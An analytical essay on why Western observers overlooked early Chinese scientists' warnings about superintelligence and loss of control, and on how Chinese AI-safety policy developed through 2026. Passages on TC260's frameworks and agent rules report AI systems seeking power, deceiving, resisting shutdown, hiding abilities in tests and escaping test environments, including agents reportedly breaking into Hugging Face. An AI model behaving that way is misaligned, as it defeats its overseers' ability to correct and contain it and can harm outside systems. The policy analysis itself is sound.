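Jeffrey Ding described his own experience of the language barrier in McKinsey Global Institute's *Forward Thinking on China and artificial intelligence with Jeffrey Ding*, an interview recorded about three years after he started his newsletter. He had applied for an internship at a new Oxford centre on AI governance, which listed Chinese as "preferred". While researching a report, he came across many Chinese texts that few Western analysts had digested, including the 500-page book by Tencent and CAICT from 2017. He translated parts of the book and emailed them to colleagues, and the emails grew into the newsletter. His interviewer,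 Michael Chui, added that many Chinese developers read and even co-write papers in English, while very few Western developers can keep up with work in Chinese.

Researchers in Cambridge and Beijing reached a similar view in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone et al., 2020). They quote the American AI researcher Andrew Ng, who described the same "asymmetry" in 2017, and give the Tencent book as an example of a substantial work that received little English-language coverage.

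Language was probably more of an obstacle to finding the AGI paper than to reading it, since anyone who found it could have run it through a free translation program. English speakers could still have found it through its English title, which contains the words "artificial general intelligence".

Some Chinese texts reached English readers quickly and became more alarming as people translated and repeated them. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues, the State Council's 2017 plan set the goal of becoming "a primary AI innovation center of the world" by 2030, but a widely cited translation said "the world's primary AI innovation center". Eric Schmidt, the former executive chairman of Google's parent company, then told an audience that by 2030 the Chinese "will dominate the industries of AI". MERICS still used the stronger version in 2021. The softer wording comes from a Chinese author and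 from participants in a workshop on cooperation, who may have had their own reasons to prefer it. Whichever translation is more accurate, a sentence about Chinese ambition reached American executives within months, while a paper about Chinese fears took years to reach specialists. Both were in Chinese, so language alone does not explain why one spread faster.

### The "ethics" label

Some documents may have missed readers worried about superintelligence because they were labelled "ethics". Those readers would not open a set of ethical principles, and people who opened it out of interest in privacy and fairness would pass over a line on superintelligence. This explanation fits the Beijing principles well and the Norms fairly well. It cannot explain the neglect of the AGI paper or the CAIS signatures, since neither was presented as ethics.

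Research on press coverage gives some support. *Ever heard of ethical AI?* (2022), a study of German public opinion, reviews earlier work on news coverage and calls ethics "a niche topic" in reporting about AI. When English-language articles on AI ethics discussed particular applications, they mentioned self-driving cars most often, followed by military and medical uses. German newspapers that wrote about risks stressed accountability and transparency. A sentence about machines surpassing people would not have fit easily into either discussion.

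The paper from Cambridge and Beijing is stronger evidence, because one of its five authors, Zeng Yi, had led the drafting of the Beijing principles. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues cite the principles to show how much Chinese and Western texts have in common, and quote the passages on privacy, dignity and fairness. Near the end, they discuss superintelligence and the catastrophic risks it might pose, citing Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell but not mentioning that the Beijing principles call for research on the same subject.

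Zeng could read the text, and he knew who had written it and what the clause meant, so the omission must have another cause, most likely the paper's purpose. Scholars looking for common ground in AI ethics will quote what most documents share, and most did not contain this clause. This is a fairly safe inference, but none of the five has said that this was the reason.

The paper received "surprisingly little attention" outside academic circles, according to Noema's *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance*. At least one news outlet, the American broadcaster CNBC, did cover it, according to CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk. Journalists could still write about Chinese AI governance as a matter of ethics without discussing superintelligence. Two months after the Norms appeared, for example, the World Economic Forum published Fung's (2021) *Can China and Europe find common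 ground on AI ethics?*, which discussed the need for global rules and the cultural differences between the two sides.

Such a title did not always keep a document from being noticed. The Asilomar AI Principles have a similar one, and AI-safety researchers knew them well. But many of these researchers had attended or followed the conference that produced the principles, so they did not have to judge the contents by the title.

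### Credibility

China's use of AI to track Uyghurs in Xinjiang made its official statements on AI ethics look insincere. MERICS explains that the leadership sees no contradiction because it ranks stability and national security above individual rights. In its view, ethical rules can protect the majority while the police use AI against people the Party regards as a terrorist threat. When a government with this view promises fairness, it means something much narrower than a European reader would assume, so readers are right to distrust the promise.

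However, a scientist's worry about losing control of AI is a claim about machines, not a promise. Liu and colleagues write that an AGI might redesign itself until nobody understands it, and the persecution of Uyghurs has no bearing on whether that is true. It might have some bearing on whether they believed it if the same government had told them what to write. But the State Council was promoting AI in those years, so it would have been strange for officials to order a paper on how the technology might turn catastrophic.

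Another suspicion is that China publicises AI's dangers to slow its rivals down. This argument is now active in American politics. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that allies of the technology industry criticised Senator Bernie Sanders for holding a panel on AI's "existential threat" with two Chinese scholars. *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate*, from the Washington think tank AEI, accuses Sanders and another progressive lawmaker of giving Beijing "unwitting assistance" by attacking AI infrastructure. The suspicion is somewhat plausible for the March 2023 letter calling for a pause, but hardly plausible for an article in a Chinese engineering journal.

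Distrust also explains the silence poorly, because it should have produced articles that mention the warning and then give reasons to discount it. TechNode's commentary on the Beijing principles comes close, but most other reports left the clause out. The reporters who covered the Norms reported the line about human control, whatever they thought of the government.

Distrust may also have kept people from hearing Chinese concerns in the first place, by keeping them apart. In July 2019 ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues held a workshop on trust with scholars from Britain, China and Japan. Several of them had attended or knew of meetings on the geopolitics of Chinese AI from which the organisers had excluded Chinese participants. At other meetings, "what should be done about China" was a main concern. Where Chinese participants were excluded, no Chinese scientist could tell the others that his institute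 had just published a sentence on superintelligence. The workshop participants already favoured cooperation, so their reports show that such exclusions happened but not how common they were.

### Authority

Western observers may have known that some Chinese professors were worried but ignored them because professors do not speak for the state. If so, official texts should have attracted more notice than scholarly ones. The Norms came from a ministry's advisers and quickly received press coverage and a translation, while the AGI paper received neither. But this comparison is weak evidence, because newspapers are more likely to report new industry guidelines than a technical article.

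English-language writers often gave the Chinese speakers too much authority rather than too little. Hagendorff and AI Business, for instance, attributed to China itself what researchers had written or signed. Newspapers did not require such authority of Western signatories either. They quoted Geoffrey Hinton, who represented no government or company.

Specialists had doubts about the professors' influence. MERICS wrote in 2021 that it "remains to be seen" how far scholars could directly influence government policy, yet it devoted several paragraphs to their work on ethics. Its doubts explain why it did not treat their views as government policy, but not why its account of those views left out superintelligence.

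### Vocabulary

English readers who had learned to take "safe" and "controllable" as references to censorship or self-reliance might have missed a real fear of losing control. Misreading was most likely where a text used these official words and unlikely where it named superintelligence or extinction, so it does not explain the lack of notice for the CAIS statement or the clause in the Beijing principles. The AGI paper's industrial heading could have discouraged a specialist from reading it, though nobody has said that it did. The explanation fits the Norms best, because the South China Morning Post connected them with Beijing's campaign to restrain technology companies.

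MERICS provides an example that involves the word "harmony" rather than "safe" or "controllable". The MOST committee's 2019 Governance Principles refer to harmony between humans and machines. MERICS reads this alongside the 2017 plan's call for "public opinion guidance" and suggests that the reference may show an intention to prepare society for more monitoring and government through AI. Zeng, who sat on the committee, had been using "harmony" since 2018 for the hope that people could live alongside machines at least as capable as themselves.

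Some of the committee's other members may have had something closer to the MERICS reading in mind. Still, MERICS, a specialist institute, is on record as taking a phrase from the debate about future AI for a hint of surveillance. None of the other inferences about vocabulary has evidence this direct.

### Prominence

Reporters short of time name the people their readers have heard of. This would explain why coverage of the CAIS statement centred on company heads and a few famous scientists, and left out little-known signatories whatever their nationality.

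The largest study of the subject is CSET's *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), which searched 7.9 million English-language articles published by 325 American news sources between 2012 and 2020 and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. It then looked for four recurring ways of presenting AI: as a competition, as a source of killer robots, as the end of work, and as an economic gold rush. These articles named political leaders and technology executives most often, and academics less often. Xi Jinping was among the four politicians mentioned most. Universities made up 3.5 to 9.7 per cent of the organisations mentioned, depending on the theme, and AI companies made up 26 to 41 per cent.

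The data stop in 2020, so applying them to the reports of May 2023 is an inference, but a reasonable one because those reports follow the same pattern. Fame explains less about the other cases. The AGI paper may have been neglected partly because few Western readers knew that Gao Wen had lectured to the Politburo, but reporters covered the Norms even though they had no famous author either.

The Ditchley statement of October 2023 would allow a cleaner test of whether scientific distinction decides whom reporters name. Two of its convenors, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, have won the Turing Award, so if distinction is what matters, English-language reports should mention them about equally often. A large gap would mean that being well known to English-speaking readers, or being based in the West, matters more than the prize.

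### An interest in capabilities

People who think of AI as a race will notice a powerful Chinese model but have little use for a Chinese scientist who wants to slow down. BAAI published both a sentence on superintelligence and a language model called Wu Dao 2.0. The sentence attracted little attention, while the model became, as Ding recalls, "a symbol of bigger, stronger, faster AI from China", although no paper or public version followed. The belief that China is silent about AI risk also supports the argument for developing AI faster. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* records that Thomas Mahnken's main worry at the 2025 hearing was that America was "just not going to go fast enough". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies that promote the race in advertisements and white papers, and according to a passage quoted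 in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), many prominent promoters stand to gain from it. But an interest in Chinese capabilities should also have drawn attention to the AGI paper, in which eminent Chinese scientists discuss how to build AGI with brain-like computers, and people watching for Chinese ambition seem to have missed it too. Nor does the idea of a race easily explain why Hagendorff, who criticised that idea at length, overlooked the Beijing clause.

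### What studies of the news can test

Research on newspapers gives the race explanation mixed support. In *Frame Analysis of Chinese Science and Technology Coverage in Mainstream American Newspapers*, Yang and Zhang examined how the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal covered nine Chinese scientific and technological subjects from 2008 to 2024. They found that the articles were mostly about politics, economics and society rather than science. Yang and Zhang work at a Chinese state university, where a finding of American bias is welcome, so their judgement should be treated with some caution. But their finding matches MIT Technology Review's article on the Beijing principles, which quickly moved on to the trade war and Huawei, where a clause about superintelligence had no obvious place.

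Figures from Imbrie and colleagues make the race look less important. Competition was the most common of their four themes in 2020, but its 728 occurrences amounted to only 1.3 per cent of the articles that mentioned AI. More than 95 per cent of the AI articles in the study used none of the four themes, and many were plain business news. The figure for competition is probably too low, because the search counted only words such as "arms race" or "rivalry" within 20 characters of a mention of AI. It also covers all AI news, and the share among articles about China must have been higher, but the study does not include that figure.

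The timing also gives the race explanation little support. *Mainframes*, an earlier CSET study of more than 4,000 articles from Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs, found that the share of AI articles using the competition theme peaked in 2015. In the larger sample, the share also peaked that year, then fell and levelled out. Talk of a race was therefore no more common, relative to other AI news, in 2019, when the Beijing principles came out, than in 2015.

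A more basic difficulty is that researchers have chosen to study the race between America and China for leadership in AI. *A 'New Arms Race'?* (Nguyen and Hekman, 2022) compares how the Washington Post and the South China Morning Post portray that race. None of the themes in the CSET studies concerns Chinese views on safety. These studies can show that reporters were able to frame AI as a competition, but not that this framing led any of them to leave out a Chinese warning about AI risk.

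Before ChatGPT, newspapers may have generally disliked warnings about AI, whatever their origin. In the CSET data, the search terms for the killer-robots theme included "existential risk", "human control" and "threat to humanity", yet the theme appeared in only 0.2 per cent of AI articles in 2020. American and British warnings were rare in the news too. This changed after ChatGPT. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026), a study of 12,924 news stories published since 2022 in four regions, finds that North American stories about AI stress caution more than innovation or collaboration. By May 2023 editors wanted warnings, and they put the CAIS statement in their headlines. Stories that took the danger seriously still left out the Chinese signatories, which fits a preference for famous people better than a dislike of the subject.

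### A small signal

There may have been little to notice. Before 2023, an English-language reader could have missed one sentence in a set of principles, one technical paper and one phrase in a list of norms.

Readers of the Chinese press would not have found much concern about AI risk either. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) cites a content analysis of state-aligned media in which national pride and optimism were common and talk of risk was almost absent. *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (2021), a comparison of AI ethics in China and the European Union, describes Chinese media as mostly favourable to AI, in line with the national strategy. The scientists who were worried wrote in specialist magazines and engineering journals, so a foreign correspondent who relied on the main newspapers could have concluded that nobody was.

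Western institutions may have missed similar concern in other countries. *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (2024) points out that most research on how people talk about AI deals with the English-speaking world. If scientists in Brazil, India or Japan published warnings about loss of control before 2024 and English readers missed them too, the neglect of Chinese texts would be part of a general tendency to overlook foreign warnings rather than specific to China. Nobody seems to have made the comparison, so this is a conjecture.

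The small number of Chinese experts (three) does not by itself explain the lack of notice. The New York Times mentioned Yann LeCun, who had not signed, and a single name can be news if the reporter thinks it matters. The small size of the signal also fits every case a little, so it does not help much in telling the cases apart.

### The explanations compared

In the table, "yes" means the explanation could account for most of what English-language writers missed in that case. The last column gives the evidence for each explanation beyond its fit with the cases.

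| Explanation | Beijing AI Principles | AGI paper | Ethical Norms | CAIS signatures | Evidence beyond fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | No | Yes | No | No | Testimony from Ding and Andrew Ng |
| "Ethics" label | Yes | No | Partly | No | Zeng's own 2020 paper; studies of ethics coverage |
| Credibility | Partly | No | No | No | TechNode's commentary; reports of excluded participants |
| Authority | No | Partly | No | No | None for the omissions themselves |
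| Vocabulary | No | Partly | Yes | No | MERICS on "harmony" |
| Prominence | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | News data up to 2020 |
| Interest in capabilities | Partly | No | No | Partly | Mixed results from news studies |
| Small signal | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Studies of Chinese media |

Credibility and authority are the only two entries that a reader could give as reasons for considering a Chinese warning and setting it aside, and neither has a "yes" in any column. The explanations that do better describe people who never came across the text, opened it for another purpose, misread it, or did not think the names worth printing. The published record would not show readers who discounted a warning without writing down why, and there may have been some. But anyone who defends the Western omissions as a considered judgement would have to find more of those readers than have come forward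 so far.

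## Whether the early statements predicted later conduct

If the early Chinese warnings were empty talk, the people who issued them should have moved on to other subjects by now, and officials should still regulate only what they already cared about. Western observers would then have lost nothing by missing the warnings, even if they missed them for poor reasons. If the concern was sincere and the speakers had influence, the same people should still be working on the problem, more powerful bodies should have adopted their wording, and someone in China should be giving something up to keep AI under control.

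### Where the signatories went

Several of the 2023 signatories took on more formal roles. Zeng Yi sat on the expert advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report 2025, a scientific review that the British government set up around the time of the Bletchley summit. Zhang Ya-Qin was a senior adviser to the report, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI helped write it. Andrew Yao was still a main convenor of the dialogues that began at Ditchley Park, and by June 2025 Xue Lan had signed two of their three statements, according to Singer and colleagues.

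They also kept warning of catastrophe. Yao told the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Zeng and Xue were the two Chinese scholars on Senator Bernie Sanders's panel in April 2026. MIRI quotes Zeng as telling the panel that nobody has a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough.

Their most important new platform is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which began work in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. It is a coalition of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, BAAI and research groups under the industry ministry, and describes itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. The idea of a national institute became public at BAAI's conference in June 2024, where several Chinese panellists welcomed it. Rival groups in Beijing and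 Shanghai then seem to have competed for the role. In September 2024 Zeng showed the United Nations a slide about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", a literal translation of the Chinese name that CnAISDA later adopted.

The early documents were a useful but incomplete guide to who would speak for China. Singer and colleagues single out four people who helped build the association: Yao, Xue, Zeng and the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying. A reader of the Beijing AI Principles in 2019 could have identified Zeng six years in advance, and could have identified Xue from the membership list of the MOST expert committee. Neither document would have helped the reader identify Yao, the most eminent of the four. Huang Tiejun, who had written about machine superintelligence in 2015, is not among them.

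Ten jurisdictions had such an institute by the time of the Paris summit, so the existence of one is weak evidence, but its purpose is more informative. France and India announced theirs in January 2025, and neither discussed whether advanced AI might be hard to control. China's CnAISDA took up catastrophic risk, the subject that had motivated the first institutes. All three governments had seen ChatGPT and wanted a place in international talks, so the difference may well come from the Chinese scientists who were already worried.

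The institute's purpose is stronger evidence of the early scientists' influence than the fact that it was founded, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an analyst gives even odds that the scientists had real influence on policy. China would probably have founded some kind of institute either way, say with a probability of 90 per cent if they had influence and 70 per cent if they did not. Its founding then raises the analyst's estimate only from 50 to 56 per cent. If the probability of founding an institute concerned with catastrophic risk was 60 per cent with their influence and 15 per cent without it, the founding of one would raise the estimate from 50 to 80 per cent. However, three countries are a very small sample, and Tsinghua's foreign contacts could explain part of the difference.

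CnAISDA also requires little of China. In mid-2025 it was not testing models and showed few signs of taking on other domestic work. Singer and colleagues think the government backed it mainly to take part in global discussions. One member, a centre for industrial development under the industry ministry, has little connection with AI and may be there to balance the members concerned with safety. The Chinese name puts "development" before "safety", the reverse of the English order.

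### How far the wording spread

In 2021 the MOST committee called for keeping AI "always under human control", and Xi Jinping adopted nearly the same words in October 2023. He used them again in Shanghai in July 2026, when he also asked for measures "to forestall loss of control". On 19 November 2026 he raised the point with President Trump in Shenzhen, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

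By then "human control" could also mean human participation in military decisions. After the Shenzhen meeting, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in such decisions, as Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that no written statement contained the agreement. This differs from the concern of Liu Yuqing, Huang, Gao Wen and their co-authors, who feared a machine that would not let people take back control. Officers who let a machine choose targets could still take back that decision.

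The most favourable reading of the official record comes from a memo that MIRI, which campaigns for international agreement, updated in October 2026. Some of the memo's quotations are about cooperation in general and do not necessarily show a fear of losing control of AI. In January 2025, for instance, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang hoped that international rules would make AI an "Ali Baba's treasure cave" rather than a Pandora's box.

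The Party's decision of July 2024 had more authority than any of these speeches. It set the goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system" but did not specify the risks. A provincial official in Jiangsu wrote the *People's Daily* article that connected this goal with large models, and the leadership may not have shared the official's views.

TC260, the national standards committee, has been much more specific. It issued its AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and revised it in 2025 and 2026. According to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, the framework recognises that advanced AI might obtain resources, copy itself and seek power. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) opens with a warning that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement and may come to exceed what people can foresee and control. One of its five principles includes "preventing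 loss of control" (*fangfan shikong*, 防范失控). The warning in the preface makes it fairly clear that *shikong* here refers to losing control of AI, though the word could also describe a riot or a market crash. MIRI notes that the committee also lists disobedience and deception among the risks, and covers reports of models that resist shutdown or hide their abilities in tests.

TC260 mentioned self-improving algorithms in its 2019 white paper but did not make them a priority. In 2026 it put the danger in the preface of its text. Its early concern may have grown, but a committee that had never thought about the subject could also have written the 2026 text from the considerable evidence about misbehaving models that American companies had published in the meantime.

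The new framework's wording is perhaps less significant than the involvement of the Cyberspace Administration of China, which guided the drafting. Before 2023, the science ministry's advisers wrote about human control, while the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, concentrated on content. It decides which chatbots may go on the market, and it has now endorsed a text about runaway AI.

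### What companies have to test

The binding rules that followed ChatGPT at first dealt mostly with political content. China's July 2023 regulation on generative AI requires providers to carry out *anquan* assessments, which Singer and colleagues describe as mainly a way to prevent politically sensitive output.

The standards that the Cyberspace Administration released in March 2025 put this into practice. Developers must refresh their test questions every month and get the regulator's approval before they can legally launch a model. One of the bodies behind the standards helped write sample questions in which advocating human rights can count as a threat to state power, and a public artwork as terrorism. When the China Media Project asked a Zhipu AI chatbot about democratisation in Taiwan, the chatbot replied that no such process existed. Zhipu's founder had signed the scientists' statement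 on red lines for AI in March 2024. His signature placed no burden on the company, which had to pass the political tests to do business.

In the four years after 2021, Chinese "AI safety" largely meant censorship once it became compulsory. This is the best evidence so far for discounting the early statements.

Rules about loss of control began to appear in 2026. In May the Cyberspace Administration, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy on AI agents that lists "operational loss of control" as a risk. Outlook India reports that developers must become better at detecting, interrupting and blocking an agent's improper behaviour, and at recovering from it, and that users should keep the final decision. In 2021 Liu and colleagues had asked for an external system to watch an AGI and interrupt it, which is much the same safeguard for a more powerful machine. Most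 engineers would think of such a safeguard, so the resemblance does not prove a connection.

China has also begun to draft a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents. Its final text will show whether Chinese companies must guard against the danger that the early statements described, or only protect data and make sure their systems give approved answers.

Recent accidents may be the immediate reason for the standard. On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration, called for particular vigilance about models that escape their test environments and attack outside systems. A few weeks earlier, agents built on OpenAI's models had done almost exactly that when they broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. News of the break-in could have worried regulators without any influence from an essay published in 2018.

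### Development comes first

In the 2026 framework, TC260 calls for equal weight on development and *anquan*, but in the same sentence calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority" (*diyi yaowu*, 第一要务). The leadership's behaviour has matched the priority on innovation better than the call for equal weight. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong reasoning model in January 2025, Xi and Premier Li Qiang each met its founder, and the government pressed for faster development and wider use of AI. Singer and colleagues found in June 2025 that CnAISDA had not yet turned its international work into substantive domestic policy, especially on rigorous safety evaluations of the most advanced Chinese models.

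BAAI's record is mixed. In 2019 it published the Beijing AI Principles, which called for continuous research on AGI and superintelligence, and in 2024 it hosted the panel that favoured a national institute. Singer and colleagues count it among the three CnAISDA members with substantial work on safety evaluations, though they say the nature and quality of such work is sometimes unclear. Some of these evaluations test for dangerous chemistry advice, others for output that harms China's image. That work is narrower than the research the Principles called for.

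Zeng's 2023 signature was not a reliable sign that Beijing would welcome a slowdown. When the heads of several American companies proposed moderating the pace of AI development in September 2026, the official Chinese reaction was hostile. China Daily called the proposal a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. The Global Times, which had printed Zeng's defence of the pause letter in June 2023, described it as a "Cold War playbook". A foreign ministry spokesman complained of fearmongering. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, which quotes all three, concludes that Chinese policymakers regard AI as powerful but governable and do not expect extinction.

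Still, a state newspaper can reject a rival's proposal without dismissing the danger. The Global Times argued that excluding China would increase "risks of loss of control", and China Daily complained that the proposed club had no Chinese members. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report that Outlook India also draws on, describes policymakers who had been preparing for some of the risks that worried the Americans. Brian Tse of Concordia AI, quoted in both the Outlook India and CNA versions, thinks experts in the two countries largely agree on the risks but differ over how to frame and rank them.

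### The dialogue with Washington

China and the United States held their first official dialogue under this arrangement in September 2026. A Chinese commerce ministry spokesman said in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) that it took place during the eighth round of their trade talks. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent chaired it. After Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents.

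*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) uses the American name for the talks, which echoes the last clause of the Beijing AI Principles only by coincidence. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" and calls all AI "super intelligence". The Chinese State Council's version, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

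The two governments then set 27 November for the next round and prepared for it through the trade mechanism, the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that month. Bessent expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Such an exchange would suit the scientists who had been asking for tests and red lines since 2023.

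The incident channel could be harder to set up than it looks. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then need to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

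Beijing also had reasons to talk that were unrelated to the early warnings. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and three days later Xi met Trump in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* describes the warmth of the meeting as an attempt to stop further controls. The Chinese account of the talks paired cooperation on AI with cooperation on drugs, another subject on which China had something to offer. China gives up little by offering to discuss AI safety if the offer helps it keep getting chips.

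### Concern, ChatGPT, diplomacy or rivalry

Even if China's later conduct matched the early statements perfectly, that would not prove the statements influenced it. ChatGPT changed the discussion of AI worldwide, and China might have followed much the same course after 2022 without Zeng or Huang.

| Explanation | What it accounts for well | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Early concern | The people who built CnAISDA and its focus on catastrophic risk | Drafting records that trace a costly rule to the early authors or their texts |
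| ChatGPT and later incidents | The timing, and the rules on agents | Similar rules in countries where few scientists had raised the danger before 2022 |
| Diplomacy | The Paris launch and the dialogue with Washington | Promises that appear only in English, or lapse when relations sour |
| Rivalry | The push for development and the attacks on American calls for restraint | Rules that burden foreign models and spare Chinese ones |

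The explanations are also compatible. Singer and colleagues describe scientists who were worried in the late 2010s and found an opening when Britain and America founded their institutes in 2023. On this account, ChatGPT and diplomacy made officials willing to listen, and the people who had made the early statements determined much of what those officials heard. The statements would then have helped a foreign analyst predict who would speak for China and what they would say, but not when the government would act or how much it would give up.

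Rivalry complicates the test because it can produce sincere fear as well as pretence. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in September 2026 that advanced American models could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. He was presumably sincere, but he proposed stronger *anquan* against foreign systems, which would not restrain a Chinese one. An order to delay a leading Chinese model because it had failed a test of control would be hard to explain by rivalry, since the delay would help American companies.

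Researchers could soon check some of this by comparing the acknowledgements in Framework 3.0 with the list of 29 institutions behind TC260's 2019 white paper, to see whether the same groups contributed to both. They could also check whether Chinese regulations that nobody has promoted abroad contain incident-reporting rules. The trade truce between the two countries expires in January 2027. If it collapses and China still requires its companies to report dangerous incidents and test their agents, diplomacy will be a much weaker explanation.
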